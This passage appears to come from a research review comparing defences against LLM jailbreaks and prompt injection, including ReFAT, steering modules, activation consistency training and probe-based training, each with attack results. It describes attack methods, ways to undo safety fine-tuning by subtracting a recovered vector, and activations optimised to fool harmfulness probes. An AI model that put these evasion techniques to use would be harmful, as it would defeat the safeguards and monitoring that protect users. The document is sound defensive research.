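Researchers have to compare what happens inside the models to show that adversarial training and control of activations work through the same mechanism. To show that combining them works best, they have to test the combination against each approach alone, on the same model and data. The papers below offer more evidence about the mechanism than about the combination.

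### Training with the refusal direction removed

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) introduced ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing from its activations. The set of allowed perturbations T(x) in the adversarial training objective then contains only one perturbation, which the developer can calculate instead of searching for it.

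The method depends on that one perturbation resembling what real attacks do to activations. To check this, Yu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: optimised strings, rewriting by another model, genetic search and hand-written templates. For the attacks that worked, they averaged the change in activations between the original request and its disguised version. In all three models, all four attacks moved activations against the refusal direction far more than would be expected by chance.

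A cosine well above chance still leaves room for other effects. If it were 0.5, for example, only a quarter of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested causation, by restoring the refusal component during successful attacks:

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh + m

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, r̂r̂ᵀh is the activation's component along it, and m is the average of that component over the original, undisguised requests. Restoring the component largely stopped the attacks from working.

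This is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring the component is itself a kind of steering. In the invented example from the discussion of steering, the model refuses once the second coordinate reaches 2.5. Restoration moves the disguised request from (2, 1) to (2, 4), so the model refuses it. But the same operation would move the average benign request from (1, 0) to (1, 4), and the model would refuse that too, even though it was never attacked. The test therefore shows that restoring the component is enough to stop these attacks, but not that the attacks work only by lowering it.

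The training loss for ReFAT has three parts, each averaged over its examples:

L = −p · log P(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x′)

where x is a harmful request, x′ a harmless one, and p the probability of removing the direction. Training changes the activations, so Yu and colleagues recalculate the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This needs only forward passes, which compute the model's output. CAT and latent adversarial training also need backward passes, which compute gradients, for every step of their search.

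The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Attack success is in per cent, averaged over three judges.

| Training | Optimised string | Rewriting by another model | Refusal direction removed | Forward / backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | none |
| Refusal training only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 11 / 11 |
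| Latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 / 1 |

The most useful comparison is between ReFAT and refusal training alone, which used the same data without removing the refusal direction. Refusal training did almost nothing against these attacks, so the gain comes from the removal. The same comparison on Mistral-7B gave 57.5% against 16.6% for optimised strings. ReFAT's large lead when the tester removes the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because ReFAT was trained under almost exactly that condition. Latent adversarial training resisted optimised strings better than ReFAT did, although Yu and colleagues tested a released model instead of training their own.

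ReFAT lowered Llama's general knowledge score only slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2. However, with no attack, the ReFAT model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests, compared with 4.9% after refusal training alone.

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but their evidence is thin. They ranked the direction against 99 random vectors of the same length, and it ranked near the top only when they took it from the last few layers. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is a weak attack, so outperforming 99 of them shows little about how close a perturbation is to the worst case. A comparison with the perturbations that CAT or latent adversarial training finds would have been more informative. The printed formulas also add the refusal direction where an attack would remove it, which may be a notation error.

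Some optimised strings still jailbroke the ReFAT model by getting it to use Italian or slang, which are unlike the standard English instructions used to calculate the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the direction from more varied text. That might help, but if refusal depends on several directions, as the work on cones of directions suggests, training against only one will leave the others open to attack.

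### Searching for weak points in a steering field

Chen and colleagues reintroduce the adversarial search, but use it to train a steering module instead of the language model. They found that AlphaSteer protected poorly against kinds of jailbreak missing from its training data. Collecting more jailbreaks would only postpone the problem, so they simulate jailbroken activations without using any jailbreaks.

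Their module is a small neural network f, called a potential function, that assigns a single number to each activation. It helps to think of this number as a height. Training places refusal activations on high ground, and steering takes 20 small steps uphill:

h₍ₖ₊₁₎ = h₍ₖ₎ + η∇f(h₍ₖ₎)

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which f increases fastest, and η is the step size. The gradient varies with the activation, so the update differs between activations. Where the gradient is zero, the activation does not change.

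The idea comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Here, the aim is to move other activations into the refusal region while changing them as little as possible. This requires a function whose slope never exceeds 1 and whose average value differs as much as possible between the two groups. Chen and colleagues enforce the slope limit approximately, by penalising steeper slopes. The limit also roughly caps the size of the intervention. With a step size of 0.05 for Llama-3-8B, 20 steps can move an activation by a distance of at most about 1.

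Two further losses shape the ground:

L_b = E‖∇f(h_b)‖² and L_j = −E‖∇f(h_j)‖²

Minimising L_b makes the function's gradient smaller around benign activations h_b, and minimising L_j makes it larger around jailbroken activations h_j. L_b has 100 times the weight of L_j because any gradient around benign activations would disturb ordinary answers. Neither loss determines the gradient's direction, which has to come from the difference in the function's value between refusal activations and all others.

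To simulate a jailbroken state, the method starts from the activation of a plainly harmful request that the model refuses, h_r, and adds a vector:

h_j = h_r + Rv

The vector v comes from unsupervised latent direction discovery, which searches for vectors that, when added at an early layer, cause a large and consistent change at a later layer across many prompts. A penalty keeps the 512 vectors different from one another. The length R must be large enough to change the model's behaviour but small enough to keep the output coherent. The procedure does not specify what a jailbreak is, yet many of the vectors act as jailbreaks. On a typical harmful prompt, 148 of the 512 produced a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B and 267 did so from Mistral-7B. The training objective treats the model as jailbroken under all 512 vectors, including those that did not produce a harmful answer.

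Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The inner step keeps f fixed and changes the vectors so that the simulated states land where the ground is flattest, while still causing consistent changes at the later layer.
2. The outer step keeps the vectors fixed and updates f so that the ground around those states becomes steep, the ground around benign activations stays flat, and refusal activations stay high.

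The defence is weak where the slope around a jailbroken state is small. If the slope is 0.1 instead of 1, the 20 steps on Llama-3-8B move the activation by only about 0.1, which may leave it well short of refusal.

To test what the adversarial search contributes, Chen and colleagues trained a version on Llama-3-8B whose inner step still found vectors but no longer aimed them at flat regions. Its defence improved slowly and levelled off at a worse average score. They also tried an inner step that made the model begin its answer with a fixed compliant phrase, much as some targeted attacks do. This version improved for a while, but its simulated states resembled only a few kinds of real jailbreak.

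Resemblance is measured by coverage, the share of a simulated activation's squared length that lies within the ten main directions of variation of one kind of real jailbreak. Coverage rose along with robustness in the full method and stayed low without the adversarial search. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the measure averages only the 20 best-aligned states, and both coverage and robustness would tend to rise as training continued. Chen and colleagues call coverage an interpretive proxy.

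The shape of the potential seems to matter less. On Mistral-7B, the StrongREJECT scores under optimised strings were 8.1% for one step with a linear map, 7.5% for several steps with a linear map, and 7.1% for several steps with the neural network.

These ablations are good evidence that adversarial search improves this steering method. They don't show whether the resulting method works better than adversarially training the language model itself with the same simulated states, and the third view depends on that comparison. Chen and colleagues also warn that requests written in ciphers or other encodings may produce activations that adding a single vector can't reach.

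### Matching a disguised request to the plain one

A model that complies with a disguised harmful request will often refuse the same request when it is made plainly, so the model only has to learn to refuse the disguised version too. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching this. It also covers sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

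Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which works on a model's outputs. The developer collects the model's own answers to plain requests, then fine-tunes it to give the same answers to disguised versions of those requests. The newer method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), works on the model's activations and does not require collected answers.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced the activations on the prompt with those from a neutral version of the question. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%, or 65% when they replaced the activations in only one middle layer. A developer can't do this for live traffic, because the neutral version of a user's prompt isn't available.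 Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to produce the neutral version's activations by itself.

The loss, as Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, write it, is

L_ACT = E Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_θ(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

where h_θ comes from the model in training and h₀ from a frozen copy of the original. The sums run over every layer ℓ and over the tokens t that both prompts share at the end. The same loss on ordinary instructions, with no disguise, keeps their activations close to the original values.

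In the invented example, the disguised request is at (2, 1) and the average plain harmful request at (1, 4), so the loss is 1² + 3² = 10. Steering with a strength of 0.75 would move the disguised request to (2, 4), which is enough for a refusal but leaves a loss of 1. ACT is also meant to remove the remaining difference in the first coordinate, which comes from the disguise.

The choice of tokens turned out to matter. When Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every position, the model's behaviour became unstable, so they kept only the ending that both prompts have in common. A thorough rewrite of a request may share no wording with the original. About six tokens then remain: those that close the user's turn, open the model's turn and, in a reasoning model, begin its reasoning. (A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers.)

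The loss covers every coordinate at every layer for six tokens, so in a model with 36 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, each pair of prompts supplies about 885,000 numbers to match. This may be why a small dataset is enough. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell trained each model on 100 pairs of plain and disguised harmful requests, plus 100 ordinary instructions. Their defence against prompt injection used 500 of each. BCT trained on the same pairs but also needed the original model's complete answers, of up to 8,192 tokens each, including reasoning.

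The two papers reach different conclusions about which method works better. Irpan and colleagues tested Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its reasoning switched off) and found the methods equally good against sycophancy and BCT slightly better against jailbreaks. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell tested five reasoning models and found ACT generally more robust once attackers adapted to the defence. They think BCT ties a safe answer to a safe chain of reasoning, so an attack that corrupts the reasoning also corrupts the answer, while ACT makes the model commit to a safe answer before it starts reasoning.

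In one test, each defended model received compliant reasoning from the undefended model and wrote only the answer. The ACT versions of all five models refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT versions complied. In a harder test on Qwen3-8B, the answer also began with a compliant sentence, and the ACT version still refused all 82 requests.

Neither method can improve on the model's response to plain requests. If the original model answers a harmful request when someone makes it directly, consistency training will teach it to answer the disguised version too. ACT is also not adversarial training in the full sense, because it trains the model on attacks that worked on the undefended version and doesn't include a search for new ones as the model improves.

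### A steering vector recovered from the trained model

The main evidence for the third view comes from what ACT changed inside the models. For each layer, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell subtracted the undefended model's activations from the ACT model's on the same jailbreaks, at the shared tokens, and averaged the results:

d(ℓ) = normalise( E[ h_ACT(ℓ, t) − h_base(ℓ, t) ] )

They then used d as a steering vector at later layers. If training had mainly added a shift in this direction, adding αd to the undefended model should make it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting αd from the ACT model should make it comply with them. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen3-8B as percentages.

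| Strength α | Undefended model + αd, jailbreaks | ACT model − αd, jailbreaks | Undefended model + αd, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 94.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 20.7 |

At the strongest setting, the two models almost swap behaviour. The researchers read a sample of the weakened ACT model's answers and confirmed that it had complied. This is fairly strong evidence that, in Qwen3-8B, steering can reproduce or undo much of what fine-tuning taught the model about jailbreaks. The ability to undo it is a risk for open models, because anyone who has the weights from before and after training can calculate d and subtract it.

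Steering with the vector d reproduces the shift in activations that ACT produces, but applies it to every prompt. ACT's weights can respond differently to different prompts, and its training includes a term that keeps benign activations in place. At α = 5, steering refused no benign prompts but missed almost two-fifths of the jailbreaks. At α = 10, it caught every jailbreak but refused about a fifth of the benign prompts. Fixed steering with an ordinary refusal vector has the same problem.

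Subtracting d is also a less specific test than it seems. Removing the refusal direction makes even ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests, so subtracting any vector that overlaps enough with that direction would probably weaken ACT's defence, regardless of how training produced that defence. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell report neither the angle between d and the usual refusal direction nor a control with random vectors of the same length. Without these results, the idea that ACT and ordinary refusal share a mechanism is only a reasonable guess.

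Only the two Qwen3 models showed the clean exchange. The smaller one, Qwen3-1.7B, needed a strength of 20, at which it refused 56% of benign prompts. Adding d to Gemma-4-E4B raised its refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to 34%, but subtracting d from its ACT version left the defence intact. Phi-4-reasoning showed effects in both directions, though a fair number of empty answers made them less clear. GPT-OSS-20B refused 53% of jailbreaks with d added, but this figure means little without its normal refusal rate, because the undefended model had given harmful answers to only 12% of the static jailbreaks. The researchers suspect that the layers and strengths need tuning for each model. Another possibility is that the other three models learned something less linear.

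Evidence from BCT suggests there is no single shared mechanism. ACT and BCT both make the model treat plain and disguised prompts alike, but according to Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, earlier work by Irpan and colleagues found that ACT brings the activations for the two prompts closer together while BCT moves them further apart. Like BCT, adversarial training works mainly through outputs, so it might resemble BCT more than ACT. A much more direct test of the third view would be to extract the same difference vector from a model trained with CAT or latent adversarial training and steer with it.

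### Keeping harmful states readable

Adversarial training can also protect a probe. Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can optimise an input so that the activations look benign to a probe while the model still writes a harmful answer. They called these obfuscated activations. Their response, obfuscated adversarial training, has the following steps:

1. Train a probe to separate harmful from benign activations, then freeze it.
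2. Search for changes to the prompt's embeddings that lower the probe's harmfulness score.
3. Update the model, not the probe, so that the frozen probe flags the harmful activations again.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The outer step here trains the model to keep its harmful states detectable by a probe, rather than to refuse, so that the surrounding system can stop the answer. Bailey and colleagues found that an attacker then needs more optimisation to fool the probe, but can still do so. One possible reason is that the model can learn to trigger a fixed probe by adding a separate signal along the probe's direction. An attack that suppresses this signal could leave the harmful computation running.

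*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes for the opposite purpose, to make harmful states less common. For a linear probe z(h) = w·h + b that is positive on harmful text, the loss on each token of the model's own answers is

max(0, 1 + z(h))

plus a term that preserves ordinary behaviour. The loss reaches zero once the activation is on the benign side by a margin of 1. With a frozen probe, the model's activations crossed the boundary while its answers stayed harmful. Refitting the probe after every update fixed this, and harmful answers became much less common. A fresh probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards about as well as in the original model, so the training had not simply hidden it.

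This alternation resembles adversarial training, except that the defender keeps updating the probe and nobody searches for inputs. Freezing the probe is less risky in obfuscated adversarial training, where each update raises the probe's score on harmful text instead of lowering it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained models including a Llama-3-8B whose refusal direction had already been removed. After training, this model still rarely refused. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as a delicious dish. Further attempts to remove a refusal direction did little to weaken the defence, presumably because it didn't depend on refusing. If that result holds up, the strong version of the third view is wrong, because a model can become safer through its activations without using the refusal mechanism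 that ReFAT trains against.

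## Which defences hold against attacks they were not built for

Developers can train and test a model only on known attacks, but attackers can read about the defence and try something else. Published tests recreate this situation with varying rigour. The easiest tests replay stored attacks of a kind missing from the training data. Harder ones rephrase the harmful request in many natural ways, and the hardest let an attacker develop attacks against the defended model itself. Attacks usually succeed more often as the tests get harder, and a defence that outperforms others on one kind of test can do worse than them on a harder one.

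### Stored attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether a steering defence carries over between kinds of jailbreak. They trained AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B. AlphaSteer computes a steering vector from each activation and keeps it close to zero on benign prompts. The first version was trained on one family of jailbreaks, and later versions, shown from left to right in the table, added more families. The figures are average StrongREJECT scores in per cent, which reflect both how often the model answered and how useful its answers would be.

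| Families in training | Optimised string | Genetic search | Mutated templates | Repeated rewriting | Branching rewriting | Few-shot | Average of unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 | – |
| First one | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| First two | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| First three | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
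| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 | – |

Adding an attack family to AlphaSteer's training data sharply lowers the score for that family but hardly changes the scores for families still left out. Adding genetic search lowered its score from 35.8% to 1.9%, but lowered the score for repeated rewriting only from 38.5% to 37.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that AlphaSteer mainly memorises corrections for the jailbreaks in its training data. That is mostly fair, although the first version also helped against the five families it left out, whose average score was 59.0% without a defence and 32.3% with it.

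The order of the families may have made AlphaSteer look worse than it is. Every version started from optimised strings rather than rewritten requests. Optimised strings often look like gibberish and may do little to prepare a defence for fluent jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method.

Wu and colleagues also trained on optimised strings alone, but their defence worked against other attacks. SafeInt, the small module that moves jailbreak activations to where the model already refuses, sharply reduced the success of two rewriting attacks on Vicuna. The two tests used different models, judges and requests, so they don't show which method generalises better. The SafeInt result does suggest that a steering defence trained on one family of attacks can sometimes work against others.

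In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested several defences against all six attack families. On Llama-3-8B, the average score was 14.9% without a defence, 3.9% with circuit breakers, 4.0% with their own steering field, 5.1% with latent adversarial training, 5.4% with AlphaSteer and 6.0% with ROSI, which writes a single safety vector into the weights. The differences between the defences are too small to rank them reliably, especially since the undefended model already resisted most of the attacks.

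Mistral-7B is a better test because its undefended average was 59.7%. The steering field scored 5.3%, circuit breakers 5.4%, AlphaSteer 5.9% and latent adversarial training 6.7%. AlphaSteer's six scores are identical to those of the version trained on all six attack families, so it had trained on every kind of attack in the test, while the steering field had trained on none. This makes the steering field's narrow lead over AlphaSteer more impressive, but circuit breakers did almost as well, and their training data contains no jailbreaks either.

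Replaying stored attacks is a weak test when few of them work on the undefended model. *CounterSteer* describes a steering defence against prompt injection that subtracts a "treat this as an instruction" direction from every token of retrieved text. One test replayed injections that people had written for a public red-teaming challenge, in 2,052 episodes. None succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with steering, but only 128 (about 6%) succeeded without it.

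A more demanding test, on Gemma-4-31B, used documents, attack wordings and framings that had played no part in fitting or tuning the defence. Without steering, 87% of the injections made the model call a tool of the attacker's choosing, and 96% of a second set made it put the attacker's content into a legitimate call. With steering, 0 of 52 and 2 of 52 succeeded, respectively. This is good evidence that the direction captures more than the wording of the training examples. However, the injections were all written before the defence existed, and nobody revised the ones that failed.

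### Natural rephrasings and the worst of five attacks

Hu and colleagues tested several of the same defences on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. An attack succeeded on a request if any attempt got an answer that scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B. The MixAT version shown also trains on optimised strings. The average comes from the five individual rates.

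| | Optimised string | Repeated rewriting | Random variations | Plain request, repeated | Requests from a diffusion model | Average | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 60 | 100 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 35 | 94 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 24 | 94 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 21 | 88 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 17 | 77 |
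| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 10 | 36 |

An attacker who can try all five attacks gets a harmful answer to 94% of the requests, whether the model is defended by latent adversarial training or by circuit breakers. Latent adversarial training looks much safer on the average success rate across attacks, at 24% against 35%, but that average describes an attacker who picks one attack at random and gives up if it fails, whereas a determined attacker would try the others.

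For latent adversarial training, the last column equals the highest individual rate, so the other four attacks succeeded only on requests where the diffusion model's attack also succeeded. The zeros and single-digit rates in that row lower the average but don't protect the model from someone who uses the diffusion model's attack.

The same two methods averaged only 3.9% and 5.1% on Llama-3-8B in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The two papers roughly agree on the attacks they share, and the large differences come from attacks that only Hu and colleagues ran. Circuit breakers scored 3.1% against optimised strings and 5.9% against repeated rewriting in one paper, and 3% and 9% in the other. Latent adversarial training scored 7.9% and 7.2% in the first, and 9% and 15% in the second. An exact match would be surprising, because one paper reports average scores and the other reports the share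 of requests broken.

Some of these attacks also allowed far more attempts than others. The attacker tried 1,000 random variations of each request, for example by scrambling words or changing capital letters, but only 20 rounds of rewriting. If every request were equally easy to break, a success rate of about 0.08% per attempt, or one in roughly 1,200, would be enough to defeat circuit breakers on 56% of requests after 1,000 variations. Real requests differ, so some must be much easier to break than this and others harder. A company that suspends accounts after repeated harmful requests could probably stop many such attackers, but not those who have downloaded the model.

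Adversarial training held up very well against random variations, which succeeded on 99% of requests to the undefended model and on none to the models with latent adversarial training, CAT or DAT. These methods search for perturbations to embeddings or activations, not to spelling or capital letters, so they withstood an attack they were not trained on. Circuit breakers were much more vulnerable to the same attack, although their designers expected them to work however an attacker phrases a request.

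DAT's large lead depends on a single column. Without the diffusion model's requests, the success rate for at least one of the other four attacks would have to lie between the highest of their individual rates and the sum of those rates:

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| MixAT | 4% | 10% |
| DAT | 8% | 18% |
| CAT | 13% | 17% |
| Latent adversarial training | 15% | 25% |
| Circuit breakers | 56% | 81% |

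Without the fifth attack, MixAT would probably come out slightly ahead of DAT. The fifth attack reverses that order, but it generates its requests with the same method that produced DAT's training data, so only DAT had trained on that kind of attack. In the AlphaSteer experiment, 32% of requests got through with DAT and 77% to 94% with the other defences. DAT's figure would count as a result on an attack family seen in training and the others as results on an unseen one, so the comparison can't establish that DAT generalises better. Almost a third of the requests still got through DAT despite that training.

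The weakness in the other defences is harder to dismiss, because the diffusion model's attack transfers well between models and so is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one. Hu and colleagues took prompts that each attack had found against the undefended Llama-3-8B and replayed them on five other models, including one version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and another with latent adversarial training. The diffusion model's requests worked on the new models considerably more often than optimised strings or random variations did. They were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.178 between pairs.

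The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5-14B, where at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. Sampling error can't explain differences that large. On Llama-3-8B, the 95% intervals from 100 requests are about 27% to 46% for DAT and 68% to 84% for MixAT. The difference between circuit breakers (94%) and CAT (88%) is much less certain.

A worst-case rate, which counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds, depends on which attacks are included. Dékány and colleagues reported a rate of 7.5% for this version of MixAT on Zephyr-7B, over seven tests. The Llama-3-8B version's rate would have been at most 10% over four of the five attacks that Hu and colleagues ran, but including the fifth raised it to 77%. A worst-case rate is clearly better than an average, but it can't reveal a weakness that none of the attacks exploits.

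### Attackers who work on the defended model

Adding more stored attacks to a test doesn't show how a defence performs against an attacker who adapts to its responses. Chen and colleagues simulated this attacker by searching for optimised strings against Mistral-7B with their steering field switched on. With strings not adapted to the steering, the average StrongREJECT score was 63.3% without the defence and 7.1% with it. The score with the defence rose to 12.6% when the search ran on the steered model, and to 15.5% when the attacker also had access to the potential function and looked for places where the steering was weak.

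Adapting the attack more than doubled the score, but it was still only about a quarter of the score without the defence. This is a respectable result for a runtime method whose inner workings the attacker could see.

Chen and colleagues adapted only one kind of attack, on one model, and didn't run the same test on circuit breakers or latent adversarial training. The attack searches for a string that minimises a loss, which ended at 0.33 on the undefended model but at 0.96 and 0.82 in the two adaptive attacks. The steering may have made strings that work rarer, or the search may have needed more time. A longer search would help show which. An attacker that adapts by rewriting requests in ordinary language might also do better than one that searches for strings.

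Shah, Brinkmann and Angell used a different sort of adaptive attacker. For each defended model, they trained a separate language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. They compared ACT, which teaches a model to produce the same activations for a disguised prompt as for a plain one, with BCT, which teaches it to give the same answers.

The next table covers prompt injection on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions. The attacker tried to make each answer begin with a fixed, harmless phrase. The static columns give averages over four stored attack types, and the adaptive columns give the share of examples on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded. All figures are percentages.

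| | Static, ACT | Static, BCT | Adaptive, ACT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 2.5 | 59.3 | 94.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0 | 3.1 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2 | 17.8 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3 | 27.6 | 37.0 | 57.4 |

Static attacks almost never succeeded against the first three models, but an adaptive attacker built on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on more than half the examples against each of them. Allowing the attacker eight attempts per example can't explain the increase. If each attempt against Qwen3-8B with ACT had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed about 5% of the time, rather than the observed 59%. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither defence gave any real protection against the adaptive attacker, although both had kept the success rate of static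 attacks to around 3% or less.

A static test can even rank defences in the wrong order. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT let through 4.4% of the attacks in another static benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, while ACT let through 29.6%. Under adaptive attack, BCT let through 57.4% and ACT 37.0%. This comparison exaggerates the reversal somewhat because the static and adaptive figures come from different benchmarks. On AlpacaFarm alone, BCT's static lead was smaller, 27.6% against 39.3%. The order still reversed, and the 95% intervals for the two adaptive rates don't overlap.

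ACT's result on GPT-OSS-20B also shows that the adaptive attacker was not very strong. The four stored attack types succeeded on an average of 39.3% of examples, so at least one of them did that well or better. The adaptive attacker, which had eight attempts and was trained against this model, succeeded on only 37.0%. The static test used 208 examples and the adaptive one 108 held-out examples, so a small difference could be due to chance, but a good adaptive attacker should have done clearly better than the stored attacks. The adaptive rates are therefore best read as lower limits on what a stronger attacker could achieve.

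ACT was much more effective against jailbreaks. Adaptive attackers, who had up to 40 attempts at each request, succeeded on 88% to 100% of harmful requests against the undefended models. The table again gives percentages, and its static columns show results for stored jailbreaks on held-out requests.

| | Static, ACT | Static, BCT | Adaptive, ACT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 | 51.0 | 14 | 36 |
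| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 18.4 | 0 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2 | 14.3 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |

Where the measured rate was zero, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT went from slightly ahead of ACT to well behind it, another case where the static test gave a different ranking.

The results for jailbreaks and injections may differ partly because the attackers started from different kinds of examples. For jailbreaks, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell gave the attacker examples made by the same general rewriting method as many of the jailbreaks in ACT's training pairs. The attacker adapted to the defended model but started close to the model's training data. For injections, training covered two simple styles, while the attacker started with examples from a wider range. Another possible reason is that the model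 can learn to recognise the harmful content in a disguised request, whereas an injected instruction to print a harmless phrase has no harmful content to recognise.

If the starting point matters, ACT's near-zero jailbreak rates are weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks than the word "adaptive" suggests. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell also warn that they didn't test attackers who can compute gradients.

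*CounterSteer* tests a runtime steering defence against a wider range of adaptive attackers. One attacker repeatedly rewrote prompt injections against an agent, a model that uses tools on a user's behalf, while the defence was running. After six rounds, it had succeeded on 67% of cases against gpt-oss-20b without a defence and 17.5% with steering. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73% and 18.8%. With steering on gpt-oss-20b, the initial injections succeeded on 14.7% of cases, so rewriting them added less than three points. A widely used filter that reads incoming text and flags injections did little better than no defence against the same attacker.

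On Llama-3.1-8B, according to *CounterSteer*, the same attacker succeeded too rarely without a defence for the test to tell one defence from another.

The defence's good results don't seem to depend on keeping the steering vector secret. When the attacker had the exact vector and computed gradients through the defended gpt-oss-20b, 2 of 52 injections succeeded. This is encouraging, but gradient searches over text are unreliable, so a better search might succeed more often.

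Steering failed most clearly against parameter manipulation, in which an injection changes a value inside an action the user did ask for, such as the account number in a payment. An attacker who could try 24 wordings per example succeeded on all 18 examples without a defence and on 13 with steering. Attacks that tried to make the agent call a different tool succeeded on only 3 of 18 with steering. A model fine-tuned with SecAlign, which uses preference comparisons to teach a model to ignore injected instructions, failed on 1 of the 18 parameter examples.

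The experiments in *CounterSteer* suggest why steering worked poorly. The defence changes activations while the model reads the retrieved text. A probe could easily read the decision to use the attacker's value while the model was writing the action, but not at the earlier points the study examined. Steering while the model wrote the action didn't remove the decision either. Fine-tuning can affect the computation at every stage, which may be why SecAlign worked. But SecAlign's training data included the kinds of framing used in the search, so it was tested on a more familiar attack.

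### Whether training has to include the attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and defeated circuit breakers completely. They compare the failure of fine-tuned defences with earlier experience on image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks didn't generalise. In their view, only adversarial training that optimises attacks inside the training loop has been shown to give meaningful robustness, and only within the space of attacks it optimises over.

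Their explanation fits AlphaSteer, which learned the attack families in its training data and did much worse on others. It also fits the DAT ablation, where training on generated requests alone gave little protection against random variations, but adding a search inside the training loop stopped them.

The explanation fits circuit breakers less well. Nasr and colleagues group them with defences that train on existing attacks, but Zou and colleagues trained them on harmful requests and answers that included no jailbreaks, so they can't have overfitted to known attacks. A more plausible explanation is that the attackers found harmful answers whose activations the training had not moved far enough, perhaps because those answers differed too much from the training examples. If so, the defence failed because its limited sample of harmful texts did not represent the rest.

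The restriction to attacks used during optimisation also matters more for text than for images. Research on image classifiers usually limits the attacker to small changes in pixels, so training can search the same space of attacks as the test. Someone typing a request faces no comparable limit. CAT and latent adversarial training both search for attacks during training, yet requests from the diffusion model succeeded against them 88% and 94% of the time. This is consistent with the claim by Nasr and colleagues, because those requests lie outside the space of small perturbations. But a model can satisfy their condition and still offer little protection in practice.

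Their experiments mostly test the negative half of the argument. The twelve defences included prompts, filters and fine-tuned models, but not R2D2, CAT, latent adversarial training or DAT. The closest was a prompt-injection detector trained with a minimax objective, which pits an attacker against the defence during training, and it failed too. Training against an attacker is evidently not enough on its own, and a lot depends on how strong and varied that attacker is.

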